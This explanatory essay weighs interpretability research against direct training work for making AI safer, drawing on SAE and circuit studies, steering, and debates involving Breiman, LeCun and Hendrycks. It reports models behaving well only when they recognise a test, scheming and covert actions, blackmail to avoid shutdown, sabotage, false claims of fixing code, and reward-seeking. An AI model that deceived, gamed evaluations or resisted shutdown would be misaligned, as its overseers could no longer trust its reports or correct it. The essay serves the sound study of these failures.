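# Is interpretability research more useful than improving AI training directly? The arguments and the evidence

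## What is being compared

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI. They get their abilities from training on data, not from instructions written by a programmer, so nobody fully knows how a finished network works. Other researchers try to improve the same systems by changing the training, and then check whether the finished product behaves better.

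Both kinds of work draw on the same scarce resources. Few people have the skills, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, estimates that 30 to 60 people work full time on one branch of interpretability. Computing power is expensive. Time may also be short. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, worries that AI could become very powerful before anyone learns to interpret it. The practical question is where one more researcher, or one more million dollars of computing, would do more good.

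### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The output depends on the model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. In pretraining, developers run text through the model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text, including text that is false or vicious.

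Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The Allen Institute for AI, in the United States, has published every stage of the process for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and training on another 100 billion selected tokens then improved mathematics, code and general knowledge. Next, the model learned to imitate examples of good answers. It then trained on pairs of answers, one better than the other, to make the better kind more likely. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems, for example in mathematics, a program checked the attempts, and training reinforced whatever led to the correct ones. The larger model, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, at a cost Ettinger and colleagues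 put at $2.75 million.

Test scores guided the whole process. The team built a suite of benchmarks, tried out its choices on small models and kept what scored well. In post-training, it ran each stage several times with different settings. None of this required anyone to know how the model solves a problem. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers "only need to design the training process". Amodei quotes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of the field, as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant grows but not its exact shape. Similarly, developers choose an architecture, data and a training algorithm, but they don't design the mechanisms that result.

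### Inside the network: Dallas, Texas, Austin

A competent language model will complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Amodei uses this case to illustrate what interpretability can reveal. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies it in detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Two explanations fit the answer equally well if we see only the model's output. The model may have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training text, or it may first get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

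An obvious way to read a model is to look at its neurons, the hidden units of the network. For each input, a neuron takes a single value, its activation, which the network computes from the activations of earlier units. The model would be easy to read if each neuron had a high activation for only one thing, such as Texas, but most neurons don't work that way. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They also make the connections between neurons harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings connects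 to another with five, that single connection is effectively 25 connections between meanings.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's reasoning, that the network represents internally, such as "this concerns Texas". Features can overlap because a feature can be a direction in the space of activations and doesn't need its own neuron. In a layer with two neurons, for example, the activations define a point on a plane, which has room for three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Every neuron then takes part in at least two features, which makes it look polysemantic. When only one feature is active, the point lies along that feature's direction, so the feature is easy to identify. When two are active, they interfere and are harder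 to tell apart. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. This is plausible, since a specific topic such as Texas comes up in very little text.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Write x for the list of activations in a layer. The SAE approximates it as

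x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

where each d is the direction of one feature, each f(x) is the strength of that feature on this input, and b is a constant. Training pushes the sum towards the real x and at the same time penalises the total size of the f terms, which drives most of them to zero. Nobody tells the SAE which features to find. People, or another AI system, label them afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them. Bricken and colleagues started from a layer of 512 neurons and 8 billion samples of its activations, and concentrated on a run that gave 4,096 features. Eight months later Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Anthropic found more than 30 million features there, according to Amodei, who suspects that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts.

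Lindsey and colleagues studied the Dallas sentence using a relative of the SAE whose features stand in for the model's neurons. They found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, that features for "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital, and that the Texas features and this group together activate features that promote the word "Austin". These features form a circuit, which is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

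The researchers tested this hypothesis about the stand-in by interfering with the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the name-a-capital features, it gave completions that were not capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento". A purely memorised ending would not have changed in this way, so the model does take the two steps, although it also uses a shortcut to the answer.

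This case was chosen from the method's successes. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and the stand-in captures the original imperfectly. Even for a prompt of only tens of words, a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the research.

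Probing and steering are simpler methods that don't require a circuit. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property chosen in advance. To build a Texas probe, they would collect activations from sentences about places in Texas and places elsewhere, then train a classifier to tell them apart. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations, so a successful Texas probe would show that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it to reach "Austin". Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations to change what the model does. Swapping California for Texas was a form of steering. In a better-known example, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

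### Direct training work, and the tests everyone uses

Direct training work changes the data, objectives, rewards or architecture and judges the result by the model's behaviour, without studying its internals. For example, in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models pick up bad behaviour partly from the many texts, including fiction, in which AI systems behave badly. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights and varied only the material about AI. One model got extra synthetic documents, about 1% of its training text, in which AI systems make the right choice when the stakes are high. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was "misaligned", such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the extra documents picked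 it 9% of the time. On a separate set of scenarios, for which the team had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Each training run took about 20,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $40,000 at the price the Olmo team used.

Tice and colleagues also trained a model on extra documents about *misaligned* AI, and after post-training it behaved better than the ordinary model. Because nobody examined what had changed inside the models, they could only conjecture that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in later training.

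Scenario questions of this sort are a black-box method, one that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. White-box methods use activations or weights. Interpretability researchers also rely on black-box testing, so it does not belong only to the direct-training side of the comparison. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), a committed member of the field, draws a lesson from the episode in which OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. Behavioural evidence exposed the problem, informal analysis found the causes, and better post-training and a better system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) fixed it. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis. Potts then imagines having to assess a model's risks with a livelihood at stake, and would pay for a massive amount of adversarial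 behavioural testing. Potts would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, expecting behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise. A flaw caught by a behavioural test therefore counts against interpretability only if someone had proposed to find the same flaw by examining the model's internals, at greater expense.

### Useful for what?

People who disagree about whether interpretability is useful often mean different things by "useful". A method might make models more capable, make them behave better or, separately, let people know whether they will behave well. It might also add to scientific knowledge. The goals that Sharkey and colleagues list for the field cover all of these uses and include monitoring a system for signs of dangerous reasoning, improving training, and extracting what an AI system has learned about the world. Critics also have different uses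 in mind. Potts uses examples to dispute the criticism that interpretability has brought no improvements to AI, but in August 2025 largely granted the separate criticism that it has not helped with safety.

An episode from 2025 shows that interpretability can be useful for evaluating a model without improving it. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it did. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition, subtracted it, and ran the tests again. The rate rose to roughly 8%. The intervention is useless for improving the model, since the steered model behaves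 worse than the original, but it was very valuable for evaluation because the ordinary tests had missed this misaligned behaviour. The 8% figure is somewhat uncertain because steering can have side effects. Nanda and colleagues say a core difficulty of such work is showing that behaviour changed because the model no longer recognised the test.

Amodei has this sense of "useful" in mind when he compares interpretability to a medical scan and training to a drug. A doctor scans the patient, prescribes the drug and scans again, so it is odd to ask which of the two is more useful. But the analogy assumes that the scan works, and a critic can accept the analogy and still think good behavioural tests are a better scan.

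Research can produce scientific knowledge without any practical gain. Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel pathways, one that estimates the sum and one that calculates the last digit exactly. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This finding doesn't make the model better at addition, but it gives a reason to distrust models' explanations of themselves, which matters to anyone who hopes to check a model by asking it.

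### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers also disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computations a trained network has learned, and its ambitious form aims "to fully understand how neural networks work" (Gao, 2025). *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, compares partial and full understanding to two ways of fixing software. A programmer can insert print statements, each of which gives a few bits of information and may mislead, or use a debugger and notice several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works has some idea of which changes would break it, and can apply that knowledge to AI systems quite unlike the present ones.

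Pragmatic interpretability researchers accept partial understanding and apply the simplest method that works to a specific safety problem. Nanda and colleagues, whose team at Google DeepMind has moved from ambitious to pragmatic interpretability, want researchers to measure their progress on proxy tasks, which can be tested on today's models and stand in for goals that nobody can test yet. Their leading example is work on Sonnet 4.5. The goal is to evaluate future models that recognise tests, and the proxy task is to suppress that recognition in a model that already has it. The tool that worked best was a simple steering direction, which the researchers derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did not beat it, despite the effort the field had put into them. The researchers succeeded with a very incomplete understanding of what else was happening in the model.

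Many criticisms of interpretability apply only to the ambitious programme. If large networks are too intricate for anyone to reverse-engineer, that programme cannot reach its goal of a complete account, but a steering direction that exposes a broken test is still just as useful. The objection that simpler methods work as well applies to elaborate tools in either programme, and pragmatic researchers are among those who raise it.

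The boundary is not sharp. One reader of Gao's essay replied that no human could keep every detail of an AI system in mind, and that if "full understanding" means only well-supported answers to particular questions, it is unclear why it should still be called ambitious. The Dallas study falls somewhere in between, because it traces a real computation step by step through a commercial model but leaves most of what the model does with that one sentence unexplained.

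## The case for working on training directly

Engineers have often built things that worked before anyone could explain why they worked. Many AI researchers think that their own field has advanced in the same way and should carry on doing so. Their argument against spending much on interpretability runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineering succeeds or fails by its results.
2. The large gains in AI came from more data, larger scale and better training methods, and nobody needed an account of the internals to achieve them.
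3. Developers can measure a model's behaviour and train on it directly.
4. Therefore, the effort that now goes into explaining models would do more good if it went into training them.

No single author defends all four steps. They come from debates that predate chatbots, in which people mostly wanted more accurate or more capable systems and seldom had safety in mind. A step that holds for making a model better at chess may not hold for making it honest, so each step needs checking for both capability and safety.

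### Judging by results

The classic defence of judging by results comes from statistics. Leo Breiman joined Berkeley's statistics department after thirteen years as a consultant, and the research he found there dismayed him. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) describes two groups of statisticians, who differ in how they would predict an outcome y, such as whether a hospital patient survives, from a list of measurements x. Most (98%, by Breiman's estimate) would assume that a simple random process produced the data, for example that y depends on a weighted sum of the measurements plus some noise. They would estimate the weights and use them to tell which measurements matter. The other 2% would treat the process as unknown, look for any function f(x) that predicts y, and judge it by its accuracy on data they had set aside.

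Breiman compared the two approaches on the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that every patient survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, had an error rate of 17.4%, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had one of 12.3%. The regression ranked variables 7 and 11 as the most important, but a regression on those two alone did worse than predicting that everyone survives. The forest ranked variables 12 and 17 highest, and a forest using either one alone had an error rate of only 14.3%. The model that was easier to interpret therefore gave a misleading picture of which variables mattered. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, and advised researchers to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

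That advice puts understanding second but doesn't dismiss it. Breiman found the important variables by scrambling the values of one variable at a time and measuring how much the forest's errors increased, which is a black-box method of explanation. But he was using the forest to learn about hepatitis, whereas interpretability researchers want to learn about the model itself.

In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, the statistician David Cox objected that people often need predictions for conditions quite unlike those that produced their data. He gave the example of predicting how cancer rates in the United States would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Cox thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman disputed much of Cox's comment but agreed with this part. The objection does little to weaken the case for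 working on training directly to improve capability, because a developer can usually gather data from the new conditions and train again, as Breiman himself recommended to another commentator. It matters more for safety, because people worry most about situations in which a model has more power or less supervision than it had in any test, and developers may get data from those situations only after the damage has happened.

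Another of Breiman's experiments shows why a good test score might not carry over to new inputs. He trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, from different random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Models with equal scores can therefore work differently inside, and they may behave differently on inputs that the test left out. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) uses the existence of many equally good models to argue against Breiman's preference for black boxes, and recommends interpretable models for prediction. Developers of large language models can't currently follow that recommendation, because all the good ones are opaque.

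Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in a 2018 interview with *Wired* that regulators should judge AI systems by their performance, for example by running experiments to see whether a system is biased. He said it would be a complete disaster if regulators insisted that people be able to explain how their AI systems work. Humans can't explain most of what they do either, he said, and make up a story when someone asks. Lipton (2017) had already responded to the comparison with humans in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, arguing that hardly anyone who makes it stops asking other people for their reasons. Lipton was equally critical of researchers who promised interpretable models, because few of them had defined "interpretable" or asked doctors what they wanted to know.

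Hinton objected to making explanation a legal condition for using AI. Someone can agree with him and still want to fund research on how AI systems work internally. The comparison with humans is also less reassuring than it looks, because an employer who hires on a gut feeling can draw on long experience of other people, while nobody has comparable experience of a new kind of AI system.

### Inventions before theories

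In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, used an award speech at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to say that machine learning had become alchemy. Its practitioners had many tricks that worked and little idea why. Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, found this insulting and wrong. He replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions have almost always come before the theory. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. Theorists, he argued, like simple phenomena and won't take up a complicated one until it has practical importance. He also argued that the demand for theory had done harm before. By his account, the field abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although they worked well, because nobody could guarantee that their training would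 converge.

Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, granted that alchemical methods are important because they speed researchers up and fix immediate problems. He wanted simple experiments and theorems that would let newcomers learn what the experts knew. Rahimi and Ben Recht then explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that by rigour they chiefly meant better experiments, of the kind physicists run to explain a complex system. They asked for "more effort in justification, not less invention". They also corrected one of their examples of mysterious instability. A colleague had traced it to an ordinary bug, in which a change in rounding turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and led to divisions by zero.

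After these clarifications, little disagreement remained about what researchers should do. LeCun was arguing against people who would refuse to use a method until they had a theory of it, while most interpretability researchers study networks that already work and don't ask anyone to wait. But the same history makes Potts reluctant to dismiss interpretability or any other unpopular field, because researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end. The history is weak evidence for either side, since people forget the ideas that were rightly neglected.

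The steam engine, LeCun's best-known example, supports both sides. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. Engineers improved engines for more than a century without that theory, but they did study what happened inside them. In the 1760s, while repairing a model of Newcomen's engine, James Watt investigated why it used so much steam. He found that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder, which cooled at every stroke, so he condensed the steam in a separate vessel to keep the cylinder hot. Watt found and fixed a specific fault without a general theory of heat engines, much as pragmatic interpretability researchers hope to do with AI models.

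Carnot's theory later provided something that tinkering could not, a limit on every possible engine. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T₁ and releases it at a lower temperature T₂ can turn at most

1 − T₂/T₁

of the heat into work. If the steam is at 450 kelvin and the surroundings are at 300, the limit is one third, however well someone builds the engine. The formula also indicates what to try next, which is a hotter source of heat. Advocates of ambitious interpretability hope for theories with this kind of reach. LeCun's side can answer that Carnot had a century of working engines to think about.

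Both lessons are about power and efficiency. As for safety, boiler explosions were obvious, so engineers could count them and see whether a new design had fewer. Cryptography is a more worrying precedent. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post by a cryptography teacher about the Rahimi dispute, compares cryptography before Claude Shannon and other theorists to alchemy. The Vigenère cipher was reputed to be unbreakable for about three centuries, until Friedrich Kasiski published a general method of breaking it in 1863. The sender of a coded message gets no signal when an enemy reads it, so a long record without known failures is weak evidence of security. A model that may be concealing its misbehaviour is closer to this case than to the boiler, because its failures may also go unnoticed.

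Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gives the second premise its most direct support. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their systems. This helped at first, but then progress levelled off, and a general method that could exploit more computing power overtook it. In chess, a program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search and learning from self-play had similar success in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton adds that working on one approach takes researchers' time away from the other.

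This is good evidence about what people should put into an AI system. Interpretability researchers mostly try to find out what is already there. Someone who finds the Texas features in a language model hasn't taught it anything about Texas. Sutton wants AI agents that can make their own discoveries, and asking what they have discovered is consistent with that. His lesson does apply when researchers use their findings to redesign a model by hand, but Potts denies that improvements from interpretability have to take that form. One of his examples is the way language models keep track of word order. Researchers studied the limitations of early schemes, which encoded each token's absolute position, and found others that work for much longer texts. More computing power would not have fixed the old schemes. Potts calls this interpretability "in a broad sense", but a sceptic could just as well call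 it good engineering.

The second premise is therefore largely true for capability. The safety record is shorter, but so far it also favours direct work. Potts attributes most of the gains in safety up to August 2025 to behavioural tests, trial-and-error changes to training, and sound software design.

### Training against deception

Scheming severely tests the premise that developers can measure behaviour and train on it directly. A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others, so it has a reason to hide the behaviour they want to measure. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried to reduce such behaviour in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the results.

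Researchers trained two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid strategic deception and covert actions, which the researchers defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. A model that is unsure whether something breaks this rule must assume that it does, and a model that cannot comply must refuse and raise the problem openly. Other researchers independently built more than 180 test situations, designed to differ from those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction.

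This is strong evidence that direct training can change a dangerous kind of behaviour, including in situations that the training did not cover. The effect was smaller in conversations typical of ordinary ChatGPT use, where deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code, fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that the two measurements use different methods and can't be compared directly, and does not fully understand why this second reduction wasn't larger. Rare but serious failures remained. The models also became more aware that they were being tested, which by itself lowers the rate of covert actions, so the thirtyfold figure may overstate the training's effect.

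Developers usually keep training until the unwanted behaviour disappears, but after any training of this kind, a model that stops scheming in tests may have either given up scheming or learned to hide it better. OpenAI acknowledges that the two look the same from the outside, and says that telling them apart probably requires "tools that tell you about the model's motivational structure". Interpretability researchers hope to provide such tools. This study, which produced one of the best results in direct training, used the models' written reasoning, a black-box method that OpenAI expects to work only if developers avoid training the reasoning itself to look good.

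Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in May 2026, looked for training that would prevent this. In three tests that gave the model an incentive to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

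The team then tried training examples quite different from the tests, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these examples worked as well as the largest set of temptation scenarios, which contained about 28 times as much text. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the team skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its character, the misalignment rate was 19%.

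Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios close to the test can be risky. It reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on other measures, so developers could no longer rely on the test as a warning, even though the model was little safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

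The research involved a good deal of explanation, none of it based on the network's internals. The team considered three hypotheses about why the Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail. Their experiments favoured the one that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, which left a gap for situations where the model acts by itself using software tools. On this view, the model fell back in those situations on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one experiment, misbehaviour became more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. These are the controlled experiments that Rahimi and Recht had asked for. The explanation led to better training, whereas the fourth step of the engineering-first argument treats explanation and training as rivals.

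Later results suggest that the problem persists. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models that act as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, visible misbehaviour is declining in the leading models, but this could mean either that they are becoming aligned or that they are getting better at doing whatever they believe their grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) examined the second possibility and found that the reinforcement learning used for commercial models increases reward-seeking.

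The third premise therefore holds only in part for safety. A developer has most of what they wanted when a program passes thorough checks, but a model's honest behavior in a test is only some evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, and the model's training may have made that evidence less reliable.

### Is analysis overrated?

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if the next researcher would also achieve more by working on training than on explanation. Sceptics who think analysis is overrated assume this, and Potts answers two versions of the assumption. In the stronger version, AI is an engineering discipline, and concrete results guide engineers better than anything as vague as understanding. Potts compares this to structural engineers saying they don't need models of wind shear, or epidemiologists saying they don't need genetics. He writes that deep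 causal theories always lead to transformative techniques and products.

The word "always" is too strong, and the claim sets no date. Epidemiology also has a counterexample. In 1854, before most doctors accepted that germs cause disease, John Snow linked a cholera outbreak to a London water pump. He could do this by finding out where the victims got their water, without a theory of what was in it.

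The milder sceptic thinks only that, while the field is young, gathering evidence in a messy way takes fewer resources than stopping to look for deeper theories. Potts accepts this as a reason for caution about investing too much in any one kind of interpretability, but he adds that anyone who holds this view should hope somebody else is taking the opposite bet. This is the better of his two replies. If theories could prove valuable later, the milder view supports having most researchers work on training, but not all of them.

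Potts also replies to people who see interpretability as mere analysis, or who say that it has improved nothing. He argues that the best techniques can improve models directly, and that every major innovation in AI came out of extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, even if the analysis was informal. The second argument defines interpretability too broadly. If all careful analysis is interpretability, then so is the investigation of GPT-4o's sycophancy, which Potts himself does not count as a success for interpretability. A sceptic can agree that AI needs analysis and still maintain that analysing data and behaviour achieves more than analysing activations, with Kutasov and colleagues' work as a good example.

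Potts advises interpretability researchers to achieve more concrete successes in improving models and to diversify away from AI safety. The engineering-first argument supports the opposite, because researchers who use interpretability to make models more capable must compete with training methods that already work very well and give quick, fairly trustworthy feedback. That feedback is least trustworthy when models conceal misbehaviour. After a thirtyfold improvement, OpenAI still could not tell from the models' behaviour alone whether they had stopped scheming.

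## Whether trained networks are too complex to reverse-engineer

Some researchers doubt that reverse-engineering a model will show whether it is scheming, because they think large networks are too complicated for people to understand. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue this in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They object to mechanistic interpretability but favour some other ways of looking inside a model.

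### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott regard AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components influence one another through weak, nonlinear connections. Such a system has properties that a few of its components would not have by themselves, and scientists usually study it from the top down. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behavior neuron by neuron. People struggle to explain even their own choices, such as why they took one parking space and not the one beside it. If models are now about as complex as people, as Hendrycks and Hiscott maintain, it is only an assumption that their reasoning consists of steps a person could follow.

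The second premise is that an explanation a person can understand must be far shorter than the model. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be at least a billion times shorter. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that if anyone could write such a summary, a far smaller model could probably do the same work. They quote Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

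Thirdly, a summary tends to leave out the edge cases, the unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often where the risks are. "This model refuses to help with weapons" could hold for a million conversations but fail in one where a user has found an odd phrasing that gets past the refusal. The essay cites the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warns that people looking for an explanation search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions.

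Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude from these premises, and from a list of methods that disappointed them over the previous decade, that mechanistic interpretability should get fewer resources. They recommend representation engineering, which takes patterns of activity across many neurons as its basic unit. Researchers find the pattern that goes with a property such as honesty, then use it to steer the model. In support, they point out that models often behave much as before when someone removes whole layers, which suggests that the organisation of the components matters more than any one of them. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, so he is recommending his own approach over a rival.

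That approach is still interpretability, so even if the essay's premises are all true, it supports moving effort from ambitious to pragmatic interpretability much more strongly than it supports moving effort from interpretability to training.

### Is complexity an obstacle in itself?

Potts replies to this sort of pessimism that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. Researchers can indeed record every activation in a network, run the same input again, and change one component while holding the rest fixed, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But people designed only the architecture and the training, and a model that browses the web and runs other programs is no longer a closed system.

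Biology also shows that a complex system can have simple parts worth knowing about. In the 1950s Vernon Ingram traced sickle-cell disease to a change in one amino acid of haemoglobin, a bottom-up explanation of an illness that affects the whole body. Weather forecasters ignore molecules but calculate how small volumes of air push on one another. Each science had to find a level of description that works. We can't infer the right level for neural networks from their complexity, and neurons may turn out to be a useful unit of description, as volumes of air are in forecasting.

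A more radical argument holds that the behaviour of advanced AI is computationally irreducible. Suppose that a rule F turns the state of a system at one moment into its state at the next. Starting from s₀, the state after t steps is

sₜ = F(F(…F(s₀)…)), with F applied t times.

If a process starts at s₀ and adds 3 at each step, its value after t steps is s₀ + 3t, and nobody has to work through the steps in between. Astronomers have similar shortcuts for planetary orbits. An irreducible process has no shortcut, so the quickest way to learn its outcome is to run it. Ecosystems seem to be like this, and some critics think that an AI agent acting in the world is too. If they are right, the best way to predict what an agent will do in a particular situation is to put it in exactly that situation and watch, and detailed knowledge of its activations gives no advantage. Coarser descriptions would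 still be possible, just as temperature and pressure describe a gas, but they would support only a limited range of predictions.

This is an analogy with living systems, not a theorem about language models. Even if it is right, it rules out less than it seems to, because irreducibility is about predicting everything exactly. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, no general shortcut exists for working out what a pattern will become. Yet anyone who knows the rules can see that a lone two-by-two block of live cells will stay the same until something reaches it. Similarly, no method can decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop, but a programmer can notice a line that sends users' passwords to a stranger. Knowledge of this kind about a model would be very useful to a safety researcher.

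The argument counts equally against behavioural testing. If only the exact situation reveals what an agent will do, a developer can't learn much from a simulated one.

### Does an explanation have to be short?

On one reading, the premise about length is plainly true. A file of k bits can take 2ᵏ different forms, so a kilobyte of text (8,000 bits) can distinguish at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ networks. A terabyte of weights can take 2 to the power of 8 trillion forms, and almost none of those possible networks could be rebuilt from a one-paragraph description. Trained networks are not random files, but nobody expects to compress one to a paragraph.

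But an explanation can be useful without containing enough detail to rebuild what it explains. "It looks several moves ahead and scores the positions" is a true and useful account of many chess programs, although it leaves out most of what someone would need to write one. Something can also be intelligible without being compressible. A telephone directory is long and hard to shorten, but anyone can use it because each entry is simple and stands alone. Much of the information in a language model, such as the fact that Dallas is in Texas, could be stored in a similar way.

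Engineers maintain programs with millions of lines of code that no single person has read, by finding and reading the part that bears on their question. Similarly, the account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas takes a sentence or two, and it is useful even though most of the model remains unexplained. So the explanation needed to answer a given question has to be short, but an explanation of the whole network does not. This works only if people can read the parts of a network separately. If each part does many unrelated jobs, a search will turn up components that mean little by themselves.

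Some knowledge may also be hard to put into words. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a book excerpt in *MIT Technology Review*, describes an experiment by Been Kim of Google DeepMind. Kim tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing AI system, by having them solve puzzles on the board, without a verbal explanation. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, though it is hard to say how fully. The physicist Mario Krenn expects that AI will soon produce solutions in physics that no physicist understands, which he calls the "dystopia of future science". But he thinks that tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable chunks. People may therefore be able to learn concepts they don't already have, but only a few at a time and with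 considerable effort.

The premise about edge cases is harder to answer, and how much it matters depends on the use. Someone looking for one particular thing, such as a model's recognition that it is being tested, can ignore most of the rest. But certifying that a model has no hidden aim requires an account without important gaps, because the aim could lie in whatever the account leaves out. Behavioural tests have the same weakness, since they cover only some of the inputs a model might receive.

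### How superposition made the problem look worse

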